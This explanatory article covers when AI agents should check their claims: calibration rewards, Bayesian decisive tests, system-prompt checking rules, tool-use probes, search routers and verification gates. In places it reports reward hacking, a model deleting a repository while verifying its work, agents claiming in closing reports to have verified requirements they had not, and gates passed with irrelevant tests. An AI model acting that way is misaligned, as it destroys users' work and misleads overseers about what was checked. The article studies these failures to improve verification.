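The positive numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight on confidence. A right answer earns at least 1, even if the agent states 0% confidence, because the term multiplied by $\beta_1$ is never negative. A wrong answer earns at most 0. Any right answer therefore beats any wrong one by at least one point, so the agent can't make up for an error by stating low confidence.

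Keeping right answers ahead doesn't require a new formula, though, because the first reward does this for any $\lambda$ below 1, leaving a gap of $1-\lambda$ between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, MSCR is the first reward with $\lambda=\beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by $1+\beta$. With both at 0.5, it is 1.5 times the version with $\lambda=1/3$, which the researchers also tested.

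MSCR differs in substance only when its two weights differ, and then the best confidence to state is no longer the true one. An agent with probability $p$ of being right maximizes its average reward by stating

$$r=\frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, an agent with a 50% chance of being right should state 33%. A developer might accept that bias to discourage overconfidence, but the stated number would no longer match the agent's chance of being right.

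These are the results for the smallest model, using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The ranking column gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Reward | Accuracy on Natural Questions | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 60% | 34.8% | 0.610 |
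| First reward, $\lambda=1$ | 22.3% | 0.091 | 94% | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| First reward, $\lambda=1/3$ | 44.5% | 0.307 | 68% | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 70% | 36.6% | 0.192 |

With $\lambda=1$, the agent's confidence was excellent, but the agent got only about half as many Natural Questions right. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. The last two rows are nearly the same, as we would expect from the algebra when the weights are similar. Both rewards make the agent's confidence much more useful without reducing the number of questions it gets right.

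A better source improved calibration about as much on SimpleQA Verified, the set of 1,000 questions. Replacing the old Wikipedia with live search cut the first agent's calibration error to 0.213 and more than doubled its accuracy. With live search, MSCR raised the ranking score from 66% to 82% for the 3-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 83% to 77% for a 4-billion-parameter model. In mathematics, MSCR cut the calibration error on AIME 2024 from 0.692 to 0.573, which is still very high. Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate, but these agents would still need better evidence.

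### How to choose a decisive check

A check is decisive if it would give one result when the claim is true and a different one when it is false. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has a certain option, and a web search finds pages that mention the option's name. Such pages might turn up 90% of the time if the option exists and 60% if it doesn't, since people ask about options that don't exist and other programs may use the same name. The ratio of these two rates is 1.5, so the assistant should now be 60% sure. It would need a ratio of 19 to be 95% sure.

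The shorter help text from `curl --help` is equally likely to look the same whether or not the installed curl has `--follow`, so reading it should leave the assistant exactly as sure as it was before. Running `curl -h all` once settles the question. An assistant can catch many useless checks by first working out what it would see if the claim were false.

A good way to check a claim about how a tool behaves is usually to run a minimal test under the user's own conditions. Suppose a user with curl 8.5.0 wants to know which method curl uses after a redirect when the command contains `-X POST` and `-L`. The assistant can start a small test server on the same machine to redirect the first request and record the method of each request. It then runs the user's command with only the address changed. If the server records POST twice, curl kept the method.

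A test may give the wrong answer if its conditions differ from the user's. A computer may have two copies of curl, and the user's script may call the one the assistant didn't test. A configuration file may add options that don't appear in the command. The test server should also send the same type of redirect as the real one, because curl can handle each type differently. With `--follow`, for example, the request method depends on the server's response.

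A control run makes the result more trustworthy. If the assistant sends data with `-d` and removes `-X POST`, curl should switch from POST to GET after an ordinary 302 redirect. If the server records that switch, the test can detect a change of method. Without the control, "POST twice" might only mean that the server recorded the first request twice.

A manual page for another version is much weaker evidence, though the assistant can use it to decide what to test. The page for the right version states a general rule, whereas a run shows only what happened in one case. Someone writing a script for many machines needs that rule and the version in which it took effect. If the manual and a careful run disagree, the run is the better guide to what this machine will do today. The assistant should still mention the disagreement, since the behaviour may be a bug that an update will fix.

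The simplest direct check of a claim about a document is to open the document and find the passage that supports the claim. A second page adds much less if its author copied from the first, because any mistake in the first would also be in the second.

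## Does it help to tell a model when to check?

Written instructions are the obvious thing to try first because, unlike training a model to check at the right moments, they don't require money or access to the model's weights. Developers usually put them in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message. In controlled tests, instructions change how often a model uses its tools, but they are much less effective at changing which questions it uses them on.

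### What Anthropic tells its models

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt for its chat apps, has its strictest checking rule for children's medicine. If a parent asks for the dose of an over-the-counter medicine, Claude should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and refer the parent to the dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule applies however confident Claude is, which makes sense because a small error can seriously harm an infant and the answer is on the label.

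Other instructions depend on the model's own judgement. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, includes a sample instruction that begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened". The model must read any file the user mentions before answering, but it may make other claims about code without investigating if it is "certain of the correct answer". That exception allows confident mistakes, which users are least likely to question.

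The table also draws on Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Situation | What the model should do | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of a child's medicine | Find the label, or give no number | Kind of claim |
| A message that implies an attached file | Look whether the file is there | Kind of claim |
| How to use Anthropic's apps | Say it doesn't know and point to the support site | Kind of claim |
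| Code in a file the user names | Read the file first | Kind of claim |
| Other claims about code | Investigate unless certain | Confidence |
| A product name in a fast-moving field | Search, even if the name is familiar | Kind of claim |
| A figure, name or web address, with no search available | Say that it is unverified, or that it doesn't know | Confidence |

The rules for most searches in Claude's apps are not public. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 described separate blocks of instructions for web search and other features. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but this account fits Anthropic's.

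OpenAI leaves more to outside developers in its advice on GPT-5.5. It recommends that they tell a coding agent which tests to run, what counts as finished, and when to continue or ask for help.

### Advice that changes with the model

An instruction that helps one model can be unnecessary or harmful for the next. Fable 5.1 has an effort setting that controls how much it thinks, and at low effort it searches less and answers from memory more often than Fable 5 did. Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected questions or adding an instruction that "familiarity is not a reason to skip the search". The instruction also includes a request for at least one search with the name exactly as the user wrote it, presumably so the model doesn't replace an unfamiliar name with one it knows.

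Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* instead tells developers to remove instructions such as "include a final verification step", because the model already verifies its work and the extra instruction makes it do so too often. Anthropic found that removing them saved tokens without reducing quality. Instructions to use a tool "if in doubt" caused a similar problem in Opus 4.6. Doubt alone doesn't meet the rule for when a check is worth making, because the check must also be likely to help.

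Anthropic gives no figures for any of these effects, but it does give one for a much larger change. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that current models need fewer instructions to write good code. It is weaker evidence that they need fewer instructions about checking if the evaluations score only the finished code and not the agent's report.

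For those reports, Anthropic recommends a separate instruction, mainly for agents that handle payments or records. The agent should say it checked something "only if a tool result in this session showed it" before the agent acted, and should otherwise say who told it. This wouldn't make the agent check more often, but a user could tell which claims it had checked. Anthropic warns that the instruction only guides the model and can't enforce this behavior, so a person should still approve each payment.

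### The When2Tool test

Sun and colleagues built a test called When2Tool to measure the effect of such instructions. It contains 18 environments, each a small simulated setting with its own tools. In 15 of them, the model gets a single problem, and in the other three it gets a chain of three problems, where each answer feeds into the next. The environments are divided equally among the three kinds of need described earlier (computation, knowledge and reliable execution).

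Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In one about historical dates, an easy task is to say when people first landed on the Moon, and a medium one is to say when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. A hard one is to give the date of the "Accord of Velmorath", which the researchers invented, so the model can find the date only by using the lookup tool. A program grades every answer against an exact solution.

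The researchers tested six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, the models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. With tools and a neutral prompt, they made 0.9 to 1.9 tool calls per task on the 2,250 single problems.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models overuse tools by default, though their evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, but it could solve only 37% of the test's easy tasks without tools, so it needed many of those calls. Llama-3.3-70B could solve about 75% without tools and made 1,482 calls. That number is harder to justify, even though one environment requires two calls per lookup.

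### Five wordings

The researchers compared a neutral prompt with four others, in which they told the model that tool use was mandatory, that it should use tools only if necessary, that tools were expensive and it should use them sparingly, or that it should not use them at all.

"Only if necessary" cut calls by an average of only 0.06 per task and accuracy by one percentage point. "Use sparingly" had a much larger effect, which varied by model. Each cell below gives accuracy and calls per task on the single problems. Some figures for "use sparingly" are calculated from published differences.

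| Model | Neutral prompt | "Use sparingly" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2%, 1.20 | 70.2%, about 0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2%, 0.94 | 70.7%, 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7%, 0.98 | 77.3%, 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1%, 1.07 | 93.3%, 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5%, 1.65 | 81.4%, 1.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1%, 1.95 | 84.2%, 1.52 |

The three smaller Qwen models lost between 16 and 19 points. Qwen3-32B lost less than one point, and both Llama models improved slightly while making fewer calls. So an instruction to save calls isn't always harmful, but a developer would have to test it on the model they plan to use.

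To see whether the models dropped the right calls, Sun and colleagues divided the loss in accuracy by the reduction in calls per task. For every 100 calls it avoided, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 right answers on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. In the earlier example of a coding agent, one error counted as much as 19 calls, so saving 100 calls would make up for only about five extra errors, and by that standard even the cuts on easy tasks did more harm than good.

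Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a search engine and sets of factual questions. Each cell gives accuracy and the total number of searches for 250 questions.

| Instruction | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.8%, 263 | 26.0%, 802 | 19.6%, 829 |
| Tool use is mandatory | 44.8%, 252 | 26.0%, 367 | 20.4%, 362 |
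| Only if necessary | 42.8%, 377 | 26.4%, 726 | 20.0%, 695 |
| Use sparingly | 42.0%, 353 | 24.8%, 452 | 12.8%, 415 |

On Natural Questions, telling the model to search only if necessary raised the number of searches by 43%. On the other two sets, telling it that tool use was mandatory cut searches by more than half without lowering accuracy. A developer going by the prompts' wording would have predicted the wrong results. The mandatory prompt may have cut searches because one search was enough to satisfy it, whereas with the neutral prompt the model kept searching.

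### Asking the model to think first

A model might follow such instructions better if it first considered whether it needs a tool. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated all five prompts, adding a request to reason about this before acting. With this request added to the neutral prompt, Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer tool calls, and its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 92.0%.

The same request lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models wrote that they would call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call. Across all 2,250 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made two calls and Llama-3.3-70B made none.

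This looks more like a failure to produce the right format than a bad decision about when to check. It can happen in current models too. Anthropic warns that when developers turn off thinking in Opus 5, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its reply as ordinary text. The call never runs, but the reply finishes normally, so the surrounding software detects no error. This happens most on tasks with many tool calls, such as search.

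The collapse also distorts the study's averages. Reasoning combined with "only if necessary" lowered accuracy by an average of 15.8 points across the six models, but by about 3 points across the four Qwen models. Reasoning helped in some cases. On the chained problems, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 21.2% to 55.7% when it reasoned first, and it made about 70% fewer calls.

### Reading the need for a tool

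Sun and colleagues then asked whether the models contained better information about their needs than their behaviour showed. Like Wu and colleagues' estimator, described earlier, their method reads a model's hidden states before the model starts its reply. They recorded which of 900 training tasks each model failed without tools, then trained a linear probe to predict those failures. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs:

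$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)/T}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, taken from every layer, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. The result, $p$, is the estimated chance that the model needs a tool. $T$ is usually 2, which pulls the estimates towards 50%.

On the test tasks, the probe scored a task that needed a tool higher than one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. This measure, also used earlier for Wu and colleagues' estimator, is called AUROC. Even with only 90 training examples, the probe's AUROC was above 81% for every model. The probe worked about as well on the Llama models as on the others, although the Llama models had stopped calling tools when asked to reason.

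The paper's title, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, presents this as knowledge that the models fail to act on. Another reading is that the hidden states mostly record how hard a question looks, which the probe then learns to connect with failure. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers looks hard, and "What is the coolant class for Taskforce Nimbus-73?" is recognisably about something obscure or invented. The probe also did well within each difficulty level, scoring between 83% and 91% on medium tasks, so it wasn't just telling easy tasks from hard ones. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out surface cues.

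Results on ordinary questions suggest that at least some of the signal is specific to the test. The researchers applied the Qwen3-4B probe to six sets of factual questions without retraining it, and its AUROC fell from 95% to between 67% and 80%. Probes trained on each set did only a little better on average, with AUROCs from 64% to 84%.

Asking the model directly also worked better than the title implies. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability it gave to "No" as the score. When they used this score to decide when to call a tool, the model got 87.1% right with about 0.76 calls per task, compared with 90.4% for the probe at the same number of calls. Some of that difference is probably because the probe used 900 labelled examples, while asking directly used none.

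### Turning the probe into an instruction

To use the probe, Sun and colleagues write the first sentence of the model's reply for it. If $p$ is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues the reply and may still not do what that sentence says. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task because the model computes the hidden states anyway. A higher threshold means fewer tool calls, so a developer can adjust how often the model calls tools gradually, which a handful of prompts doesn't allow.

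With the threshold at 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. It lost about 3.6 right answers for every 100 calls it avoided, compared with 18.4 for "use sparingly". That would be just worthwhile for the coding agent that could afford about five. The averages cover very different results, though:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.1 points | −21% |
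| Qwen3-4B | −0.7 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.3 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | −4.0 | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9.8 | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.2 | −34% |

Llama-3.3-70B's improvement had little to do with the probe. Between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, its accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% and its calls fell by only 6%, so the content of the opening sentence largely didn't affect it. Having any such sentence at the start of the reply apparently helped. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, lost about 10 points of accuracy even at a threshold of 0.1, where it still made most of its usual calls. Forcing it to begin with the actual format of a tool call or an answer, instead of a sentence, brought its accuracy at that threshold back to 79.9%.

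Leaving out both Llama models hardly changes the main result. The four Qwen models made 39% fewer calls and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B did better with a threshold of 0.3, which cut its calls by 38% and its accuracy by less than a point. A developer would therefore need to choose the threshold for each model, as with the prompts.

The method's advantage was smaller on the factual questions. Sun and colleagues report up to 56% fewer searches with no loss of accuracy, but they chose the best threshold for each question set after seeing the results. The 56% comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, where the method answered 39.2% of 250 questions correctly with 297 searches. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory gave 36.0%, or eight fewer correct answers, with 312 searches.

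### Getting a model to make missed calls

Sun and colleagues designed their method to remove unnecessary tool calls. The chained problems are their best evidence that steering can also add needed ones. Each of the 450 chains has three steps, so a model that used a tool at every step would make at least 1,350 calls. With the neutral prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 985 calls and got 62.4% of the chains right. With the probe and a threshold of 0.3, it made 1,789 calls and got 80.3% right. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 40.2% to about 60%.

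For the larger model, a plain instruction did nearly as well as the probe's sentence. When told tool use was mandatory, Llama-3.3-70B got 77.8% right with 1,243 calls. The paper's summary omits this comparison because it includes only prompts that cut calls by at least a fifth. The same instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only about two points, so the probe's sentence added much more for the smaller model.

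Extra checking is more likely to help on these tasks than in an assistant's usual work, because the tools are simulated and dependable and the question makes it clear what to look up. The test includes no question like the one about `--follow`, which looks easy but has an answer that depends on the user's machine. A probe trained on a model's past failures would learn to flag such questions only if its training set contained enough of them.

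Outside developers can't use the method on the leading commercial models. They can't access the hidden states, and since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has rejected requests in which the developer writes the start of Claude's reply. Anthropic could still build something similar into its own systems.

Outside developers can change the prompt, but the results for stronger models are mixed. In the experiments described earlier, written rules about reading files made Do and colleagues' agents fail more tasks, while an instruction not to guess greatly reduced invented details in Earn Honest Dollar's test. But that second instruction only had to make the models leave a field blank. Neither experiment tried the harder task of getting an agent to stop in the middle of a long job and test an assumption nobody has asked about.

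## Which system designs build checking in?

With a prompt alone, the model decides whether to check a fact. Developers can move part of that decision into the software around the model, often called a harness, which runs the model's tool calls and delivers its answers. The harness can act before the model answers, while it works, or after it has written a draft. It can also supply facts that the model hasn't looked up.

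### Before the answer: search routers

A search router decides, for each question, whether the model should search before it responds. In *When Should LLMs Search?*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim trains small models to make this decision, using the results of two attempts at each training question. The model answers first without search and then with a required search, and a judge marks both answers. The correct choice is to search if the model succeeds only with search, and not to search if it succeeds without it. If the model fails both times, the question counts as unsolved.

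For example, a model may get Lothrop Stoddard's occupation wrong from memory, and a search shows that he was a writer and journalist. Search does harm when the question is "What is the capital of Georgia?" The results support one reading, so the model answers Tbilisi or Atlanta. Without search, it asks whether the user means the country or the American state. Comparing outcomes with and without search captures this harm. An estimate of the model's knowledge would miss it, since the model can recall both capitals.

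*When Should LLMs Search?* reports that training made both models better at choosing whether to search. Macro-F1, which here measures agreement with the correct choices, rose from 0.71 to 0.82 for Gemma E2B and from 0.71 to 0.84 for Qwen3.5-4B. Gemma mainly learned to skip unnecessary searches, while Qwen also missed fewer necessary ones. The design needs two runs per training question, but it adds no step when a user asks something because the model makes the choice itself. The scores leave out the unsolved questions and don't measure whether the models' answers were correct.

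Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *To Search or Not to Search*, make the same comparison at each step of a longer search. They go back to steps where the agent searched and make it answer immediately instead, and they make it search again where it answered wrongly. They then train it on 20,000 pairs of paths, with the better path in each pair marked as preferred. Across two models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and the number of searches fell by 3% to 6%.

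The labels may be part of the problem. This method counts every wrong answer as a missed search, even if no search would have helped, whereas Kim's unsolved category separates such questions from the rest. It also counts a lucky guess as knowledge. The rate of unnecessary searches was 74% on questions that compare two things and 32% on questions that chain facts together. A model can often guess which of two people was born first, so many of those "unnecessary" searches were probably worth making.

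### Fetching documentation when in doubt

A coding model can write a call to an unfamiliar function from memory or check the documentation first. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a test of 622 short tasks that each require one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. In the paper's design, the model first writes the call from memory. A program then looks up the function's name in an index of documented functions and finds the lowest probability the model gave to any part of the name. If the name is missing from the index or that probability is below 0.8, the program fetches documentation and the model writes the call again.

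The table shows what share of the calls written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were valid. Rare functions appear at most ten times in a large public collection of code, and common ones appear more than 100 times.

| Documentation | Common functions | In between | Rare functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
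| When in doubt | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

The third design fetched documentation for 3% of calls to common functions and 51% of calls to rare ones. It avoided nearly all the harm of fetching it every time and still helped when the model had little information about a function.

However, the researchers had set the fetching program to return the right page only half the time. With a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, documentation stopped harming calls to common functions once the program found the right page more than about 80% of the time. When it always found the right page, the model's valid calls rose from 41.8% to 87.1%. So the timing of a lookup matters most when the lookup is unreliable. A good lookup can also be short, since a list of the function's arguments (about 53 tokens) worked almost as well as the full page (about 685 tokens).

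The index is a verification tool much like `curl -h all`, but it confirms only that a function exists. Used alone, it missed cases where StarCoder2-3B called a real but incorrect function, or called the right one incorrectly.

That gap matters more with libraries that change quickly. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, found 228 import errors in 100 generated programs. In 93 cases, the component existed but the code imported it from the wrong part of the library, often because it had moved. Only 28 errors involved something the model had made up. Checking only that the library exists would therefore pass many of the broken programs.

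The system reads the current documentation for every task, writes the program, installs what it needs, and compares the imports with the documentation. On 300 tasks, it cut library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and by 42% to 55% for four other models, typically after about two rounds of correction. The share of files counted as correct, meaning that they compiled and used their libraries properly, rose by 4% for GPT-5 and 12% to 16% for the others. This measure doesn't show whether the programs did what the user wanted.

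### During the answer: confidence and evidence

A system that decides whether to search before it starts answering can't adjust to what comes up as it writes. FLARE, a method from 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and searches if any word in the draft has a low probability. The model then rewrites the sentence using the results. Adaptive-RAG, from 2024, still decides at the start, but it uses a small classifier to choose no search, one search or several based on the question's complexity. Zhang, Dong and colleagues argue that such methods rely too much on the model's memory and stop searching too soon.

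Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CALVERT*, instead show the agent two kinds of score and let it choose what to do next. The first is its confidence, which combines the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct with how often it repeats that answer. The second comes from a separate model, MiniCheck, which splits the answer into claims and scores how well the retrieved text supports each one. The agent sees the average and lowest claim scores. It can then accept the answer, search, rewrite the answer from the evidence it has, or split the question into smaller ones. The prompt explains the scores but sets no thresholds.

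In the main test, two models answered 300 questions from each of four sets. F1 here measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, and a turn is one action by the agent.

| Questions | Model | F1, without and with scores | Change in turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Mistral-24B | 67.9, 65.2 | −2.61 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 71.1, 72.5 | −1.26 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Mistral-24B | 68.0, 70.8 | −0.60 |
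| | Qwen3-32B | 66.0, 69.7 | −1.87 |
| MuSiQue | Mistral-24B | 32.7, 34.7 | +0.23 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 42.6, 42.4 | −0.64 |
| WiTQA | Mistral-24B | 87.5, 89.2 | +0.30 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 82.2, 86.9 | +0.25 |

With the scores, the agents took fewer turns on the first two sets, where questions require several facts, and searched more often on WiTQA, which asks for single facts. Only three of the changes in F1 are clearly larger than chance would explain: Qwen's gains on 2WikiMultihopQA and WiTQA, and Mistral's loss on HotpotQA.

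Vinod and colleagues also put the confidence score, without the evidence score, into five existing systems that decide when to search. On 100 HotpotQA questions, F1 rose from 45.1 to 60.5 in TARG, 51.0 to 58.7 in SeaKR, 38.8 to 41.0 in Verify-and-Edit and 60.3 to 61.7 in Self-Ask. It fell from 61.3 to 60.3 in SUGAR, which took 34 fewer actions in total. The three systems with the largest gains each took 22 to 36 more actions, so part of their improvement may come from searching more rather than at better moments.

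The scores also helped in training, where the reward was answer quality minus a small penalty for each action. Qwen3-8B got 38.6 on the test before training, 39.7 after training without the scores and 45.6 after training with them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were 39.2, 40.8 and 44.1. The test had only 200 questions, but the pattern makes sense because a model can hardly learn when to search if it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Before training, however, Qwen3-8B did worse with the scores in its prompt than without them.

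Two older OpenAI models also improved, on 100 questions per set. GPT-4o rose from 63.8 to 65.8 on HotpotQA and from 36.2 to 49.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. GPT-4.1 rose from 73.8 to 75.8 on HotpotQA and from 75.0 to 78.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The researchers could not test newer closed models because the confidence score needs word probabilities, which those models no longer provide.

Removing one score at a time gave the most useful result for designers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-32B scored 66.0 with neither score, 60.4 with only the evidence score, 39.2 with only the confidence score and 69.7 with both. The confidence score described the model's answer from memory and didn't change after a search, so an agent that saw only this score kept rewriting answers and splitting questions until it ran out of turns. Giving an agent a reason to doubt its answer is harmful unless it also has a way to detect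 when the doubt is settled.

In the four combinations that Vinod and colleagues measured, agents used 2.6 to 3.5 times as much total computation with the scores, even though they took fewer turns in three of the four. The design would make sense where searches are slow or expensive, or where errors do real harm. The evidence score also measures only whether a source supports the answer, not whether the source is right. For example, curl's old manual would have fully supported the false claim that Kerberos login worked.

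### After the draft: checking claim by claim

An assistant can check the claims in an answer after drafting it. In Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method from Meta, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its claims, answers them separately and revises the draft. The original method used no tools, so it can catch a guess that changes between attempts, but not an invented package name that the model repeats every time.

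Newer systems, including EAVer and FaithDetector, compare claims with outside evidence. MiniCheck can do this with little compute, since it has only 7 billion parameters. On 300 examples, it gave a supported claim a higher score than an unsupported one 95% of the time.

Checking each claim in a draft can't reveal what the draft leaves out, such as a requirement the agent forgot. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 designs on coding tasks, including four in which a second model, the critic, reviews the work. The critic starts without the agent's conversation, runs its own checks and reports its findings, and the agent then makes repairs. Two of the four designs direct the critic to the agent's assumptions and claims, and the other two to the task's requirements.

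The table compares these reviews with designs that simply send the agent back when it tries to finish. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven models. Terminal-Bench tasks are done in a command line, and SWE-bench Verified tasks are repairs to real software projects.

| When the agent tries to finish | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
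| It must inspect its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| It must run and check its work (system message) | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| The harness rejects the work (automated message) | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| The same rejection as a user message, with time reserved for repairs | +6.0 | +6.2 |
| A critic checks the agent's claims | +5.9, +8.4 | +5.1, +6.1 |
| A critic checks the requirements | +6.9, +9.5 | +6.6, +3.9 |

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for a critic that saw only the agent's changes and the second is for one that saw its full log. Neither kind of critic was better overall. The differences in results for single models come in steps of just over one point, which implies fewer than 100 runs per model and design. A gap of two or three points in these averages could therefore easily be chance.

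The difference in cost is clearer. Compared with no verification, designs that rejected the work cost 60% to 76% more on Terminal-Bench and 48% to 56% more on SWE-bench Verified. Reviews by a critic cost 13% to 25% more on Terminal-Bench and 0% to 4% more on SWE-bench Verified, including the critic's work and the repairs. A rejection sends the agent back even if nothing is wrong, whereas a critic can give it a specific fault to fix.

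The critic also couldn't modify the work. This restriction is sensible because checking can damage what it tests. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max was given an added instruction to verify its work and deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a script the task needed, and the model failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) applies the same restriction to the component that accepts or refuses claims that work is complete, and warns that if this component starts doing repairs, "independent confirmation turns into self-repair".

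### Gates on "done"

None of the designs in that table forces a particular test to run. A stricter completion gate holds back the agent's "done" message until a named test has passed. Developers can build one in Claude Code with hooks, which are programs that run at set points in a session and can block an action. Soldani stresses that an enforced control like this differs from an instruction in a project file, which the agent may ignore.

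A gate's effectiveness depends on which test it requires. If it accepted any test, it would have let through the agent described earlier that pushed its work to the wrong copy of a project, since that agent's tests had passed. A gate suited to that task would fetch the pull request after the last push and compare its newest commit (saved change) with the one the agent had just made.

The numbers show how little an irrelevant test is worth. Suppose 70% of an agent's "done" messages are true, and a relevant test passes 95% of the time when the work is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. After a pass, the chance that the work is right is

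$$\frac{0.7\times 0.95}{0.7\times 0.95+0.3\times 0.10}\approx 96\%$$

A test that always passes leaves the chance that the claim is true at 70%, but the log now contains a pass that seems to support the claim. The irrelevant test also makes it easier to get through the gate, because it never sends the agent back to work, as the relevant test does about 30% of the time. If training rewards getting through the gate, it will favour the irrelevant test, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

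Agents have the same freedom when nobody tells them what counts as success. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes coding runs in which the agents had to invent their own final checks. In every closing report, the agent claimed to have verified each requirement. In three runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test, and the official tests later failed the item it had dismissed.

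A rule that requires a search before every answer has the same weakness, because it would accept an answer even if the model never opened a source. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) finds that models often retrieve the right evidence but answer from the short excerpts on the results page without opening the source. Those answers are more likely to be out of date and to have citations that don't support them.

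Some existing gates are easy to pass. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) includes one that prompts the agent for verification the first time it says it has finished, then lets any later message through. This prevents an endless loop, but the agent can pass by saying "done" twice. The gate in *Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small models, runs the task's own tests only if the working folder contains a test file. Otherwise it uses weaker checks, such as comparing the agent's summary with the files it produced.

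A strict gate needs a way out when the test can't run, or it will trap an agent whose task is blocked. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore separates the result "your artifact is wrong" from "I cannot tell", and never counts the agent's own claim as evidence. It also describes two ways gates decay. A stale gate rejects good work because its reference data is old, and someone soon complains. A hollow gate still runs, but the project has changed so much that the test no longer constrains anything, so nobody complains. The paper proposes running each gate on a fixed set of examples as the project changes. If an unchanged gate catches fewer faults, it is becoming hollow.

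### Facts in the surroundings

An agent doesn't have to decide to look up a fact that is already in its context. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are an obvious place for such facts, since agents open them far more often than they open API references. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, compared this approach with skills, which are packages of documentation that an agent opens when it chooses. The tests in Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* used functions too new for the models to know well. When AGENTS.md contained an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation, the pass rate was 100%. With skills, it was at most 79%, even when agents were explicitly told to use them. Without that instruction, agents with skills did no better than agents with no documentation.

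The index lists the location of each documentation page but not its contents, so the agent can more easily find the right page to check. The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents* reports Vercel's main explanation, which is that the agent no longer has to decide whether to look for the information.

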